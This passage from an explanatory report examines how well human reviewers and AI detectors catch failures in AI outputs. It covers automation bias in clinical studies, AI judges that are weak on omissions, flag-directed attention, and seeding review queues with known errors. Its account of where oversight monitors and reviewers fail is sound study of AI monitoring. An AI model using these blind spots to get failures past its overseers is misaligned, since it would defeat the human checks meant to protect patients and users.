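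| Reviewers recognise 60%, with the original detector | 888 | 1,112 |
| Reviewers recognise 44% and read all 100,000 outputs | 880 | 1,120 |

The pipeline now stops about a third of failures instead of three-quarters. Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 44% to 60% would prevent over three times as many failures as perfecting the detector on known kinds of failure. Lower reviewer accuracy also means that some reviews cost more than they are worth. Catching one failure in the second-riskiest group of outputs used to take about 14 reviews and now takes 31. If preventing a failure is worth the cost of 20 reviews, the operator should stop reviewing that group.

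In an audit of unflagged outputs, human auditors' false alarms, like an AI labeller's, can far outnumber the few real failures. In a random sample of 500, auditors with these error rates would recognise one or two failures and wrongly report about 50 good outputs as failures. A second person should therefore check every reported failure before anyone uses the count.

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues tested the review of patient messages directly, and the results were no better. Primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies that contained planted errors and missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and that 75% of them considered the drafts safe. If reviewers in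 the running example caught a third of flagged failures, they would stop about 490 a day.

The doctors had an advantage over automated checks in that they caught omissions about as often as false statements, a quarter to a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). That paper tested AI judges on pairs of clinical notes, one faulty and one clean. Eight simple judge designs picked the faulty note 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. A redesigned judge caught about 37% of omissions while flagging about 6% of clean notes, so the gap may be closing.

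A nurse who read the reply to the man with the swollen calf alongside his message might well notice that it ignored the calf. But a detector that is near chance on omissions would rarely send her the reply, so the pipeline would usually waste her ability to catch the problem. In some work, even a careful reader would struggle to spot an omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nothing in a legal draft points to a precedent it left out, so the only way to find the gap is to redo the research.

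### Deference to the machine

Reviewers sometimes accept a wrong output because they trust the system more than their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI adviser at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Clinicians could ask GPT-4o to comment on their notes and were free to ignore its advice. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records.

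The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters. In 67 of them (58%), the clinician's final notes included the harmful advice, in full in 25 cases and in part in 42. Clinicians made no AI-prompted changes in 62% of all encounters, so they weren't simply accepting everything. Much of the harmful advice concerned medication, which is easy to act on, and that may be one reason clinicians adopted it so often.

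Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice. The tool also removed a risk from the clinician's own notes in 118 encounters, so the study is not a reason to avoid using it. But it shows that a qualified person with full authority to reject bad advice can still fail to reject more than half of it.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI system gets worse during use. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the study, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also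 paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so participants chose the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time in that block. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse. When asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed.

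Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so these participants could still do the task, but they replaced right answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Few real systems fail this fast or completely, and a doctor with a patient in the room has more information than a recording provides. But slower failures would probably be harder to notice.

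People deferred to computer advice long before language models. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

Reviewers may also defer to the detector. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students looked for faults in an AI shopping assistant with the help of a detector that named the type of failure it had found. The students reported the same type on 264 of the 275 turns that the detector flagged. Their labels therefore added little to the detector's, but the agreement isn't proof of error, because the detector may have been right on many of those turns.

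### Rare failures, false alarms and directed attention

Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the analysis of the teaching videos, about a quarter of the AI scores were planted errors. Failures are rarer in the running example, at about one in eight flagged outputs and one in 170 unflagged ones. The 44% may therefore be optimistic for a review queue, and more so for an audit of unflagged outputs.

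The other seven of every eight flagged outputs are false alarms. *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI* describes alert fatigue, in which too many warnings dilute people's attention. A clinician interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* didn't want AI at all if it filled an urgent list with junk. Neither source measures how many real failures people miss for this reason.

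A flag can also draw reviewers' attention to one fault and away from others. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a company that generates short video ads for online shops. Reviewers answer six questions about each ad, including whether the product looks right in every scene and whether the script makes unsupported claims. AI judges flag possible problems for each question, and the reviewers accept or reject every flag.

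With the flags on screen, reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of the scenes in 60 ads. Two people who later reviewed the same ads without flags marked it wrong in 26%. One of them had reviewed the ads both ways, and marked 57% of scenes with flags and 19% without. Even in the slower reviews without flags, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the same ads with flags, so extra time doesn't explain the gap.

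More marks could mean that the flags helped people see real defects or that people copied the judge's mistakes. Agarwaal and colleagues can't separate the two because nobody labelled these particular ads independently. A rough calculation favours the first explanation. On a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, the product judge caught about 90% of defects and flagged about a third of good scenes. If it performed equally well on the main set, where it flagged 70% of scenes, about 65% of those scenes had a defect:

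(0.70 − 0.33) / (0.90 − 0.33) ≈ 0.65

By that estimate, the reviewers with flags were much closer to the truth. The estimate would be too high if the ads in the main set caused more false alarms.

The same data show that reviewers can miss problems the judge does not flag. Among scenes that more than one reviewer saw, 26 of the 29 unflagged product problems were marked by only one reviewer and overlooked or disputed by the rest. The same was true of 30 of the 260 flagged problems. The script judge was weaker, and reviewers found most script problems themselves. If the company had skipped the script question whenever the judge flagged nothing, it would have dropped the question from 60 of the 88 reviews in which people reported a script problem. It therefore asks every question about every ad.

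### What people find without a flag

Wu estimates that people discovered about 70% of the silent failures in his assistant system by reading its messages as a user would. They noticed, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. An output detector could not have flagged the missing analysis, because there was no output to score. The 70% is the operator's rough estimate for one system, and it covers only failures that the automated checks had missed, so it can't be used to conclude that people outperform such checks in general.

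People also seem to look for different things than AI reviewers do. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared comments on the instruction files that developers write for AI coding agents. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of the humans', while missing content accounted for 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments and 24.6% of the humans'. In 78% of the cases where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, the humans raised a concern that the AI had missed. In a separate test, three AI reviewers together identified only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. This test leaves out anything the AI reviewers found and people overlooked.

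Human reviewers can miss errors that an AI judge catches. One of the teaching videos placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and models on the same 1,131 research abstracts. A lead reviewer, a team of four human assistants and seven runs of language models each decided which papers deserved a full reading. Of the 316 papers that proved eligible, seven were found by only one of these nine workflows. The lead reviewer found six of them and the team found the other.

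This result is weaker evidence for human insight than it first appears. There were seven model runs, several of them similar, so a paper found in one run was likely to turn up in another and then couldn't count as a unique find. The models also found six eligible papers that both human workflows missed. Overall, the lead reviewer, the team and the better GPT-5.4 runs each found 82% to 83% of the eligible papers.

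Combining two readers helped far more than choosing the better one. The two human workflows together found 310 of the 316 papers, and the lead reviewer combined with a GPT-5.4 run found 307. Both pairings left almost the same number of papers to read in full. Flagging loses much of this benefit because the second reader never sees errors the detector missed.

### Whether anyone could read everything

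Reading all 100,000 outputs in the running example at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. The pipeline needs 564 hours. Reviewers would have to make the discoveries Wu describes in the 4,436 hours that flagging saves, but no operator was likely to pay for those hours.

People would also become less attentive over time. One of the ad reviewers, working without flags, marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but only 12% in the last 20, and their typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the same reviewer marked a fairly steady share of scenes. Careful reading can also take more time than the AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI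 drafts than writing the replies themselves.

A fairer comparison keeps the number of hours fixed:

| How reviewers spend 564 hours | Failures shown | Of unforeseen kinds | Failures caught at 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged outputs | 1,480 | 40 | 651 |
| Reading random outputs | 226 | 45 | 99 |

Focused review catches more than six times as many failures and gives up very few chances to find unforeseen ones. But this assumes that reviewers read flagged outputs as openly as any others. If they checked only the reason for the flag and so recognised 10% of the unforeseen failures, they would find 4 a day instead of about 18. The operator's instructions to reviewers may therefore matter as much as which outputs they read.

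Operators can also split reviewers' hours between flagged cases and ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the main US food assistance programme. It compared reviewing only AI-flagged cases with combining flagged and ordinary review. When the AI detected 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, flagged-only review brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and combined review brought 25. When it detected all of those errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combination depended less on the detector because ordinary review could find errors in unflagged cases. These results come from a model with assumed accuracy rates, not from real caseworkers.

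### Remedies for reviewers

Having people judge before they see the AI's answer, a popular remedy for deference, did not work in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who answered first ended with 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The teaching experts also judged first, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points once they saw the AI's genuine scores. There was no comparison group, so this result can't show that the order helped.

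Reviewers' first answers may be more useful if the operator keeps them. Suppose reviewers working alone are right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, they will disagree with it on about 26% of cases. If the AI starts getting everything wrong, disagreement rises to 80%. An operator who tracked the disagreement rate could catch a breakdown that hardly any individual reviewer noticed. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to monitor for malfunctions.

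In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes seeding the review queue with known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 44 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 34% to 54%, which is precise enough to expose a team that misses most of the errors it sees. Reviewing 100 errors at three minutes each takes five hours. The operator must make sure that no seeded error reaches a user, and should also measure how often reviewers reject good outputs, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error.

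Seeding measures reviewers' attention, but none of these studies tested whether seeding improves it. The result also depends on how obvious the errors are, as the range from 29% to 55% for the teaching videos shows. Like any test built from known failures, seeding provides no evidence about kinds of failure that nobody foresaw.

**Open-ended reading time.** Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the system's messages as a user, and did not allow himself to write code during that time. By his account, he kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did. This was feasible because the system was small and had one main reader. In the running example, half an hour covers ten outputs, which would include an unflagged failure about 6% of the time. A large service would need far more hours. It could take them from its random audits by asking auditors what a user would find wrong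 with each reply before giving them a list of error codes.

User reports take none of reviewers' time until they arrive, and users know things that reviewers don't, such as what they meant by a question. Park and colleagues cite research in which ordinary users found failures that experts had overlooked, especially ones that arise only in particular contexts. Users led OpenAI to its goblin problem and Anthropic to the faults in Claude Code. But reports are a poor guide to how common failures are, as Pinterest found, so an operator should use them to learn about new kinds of failure and use random audits to estimate how often failures occur.
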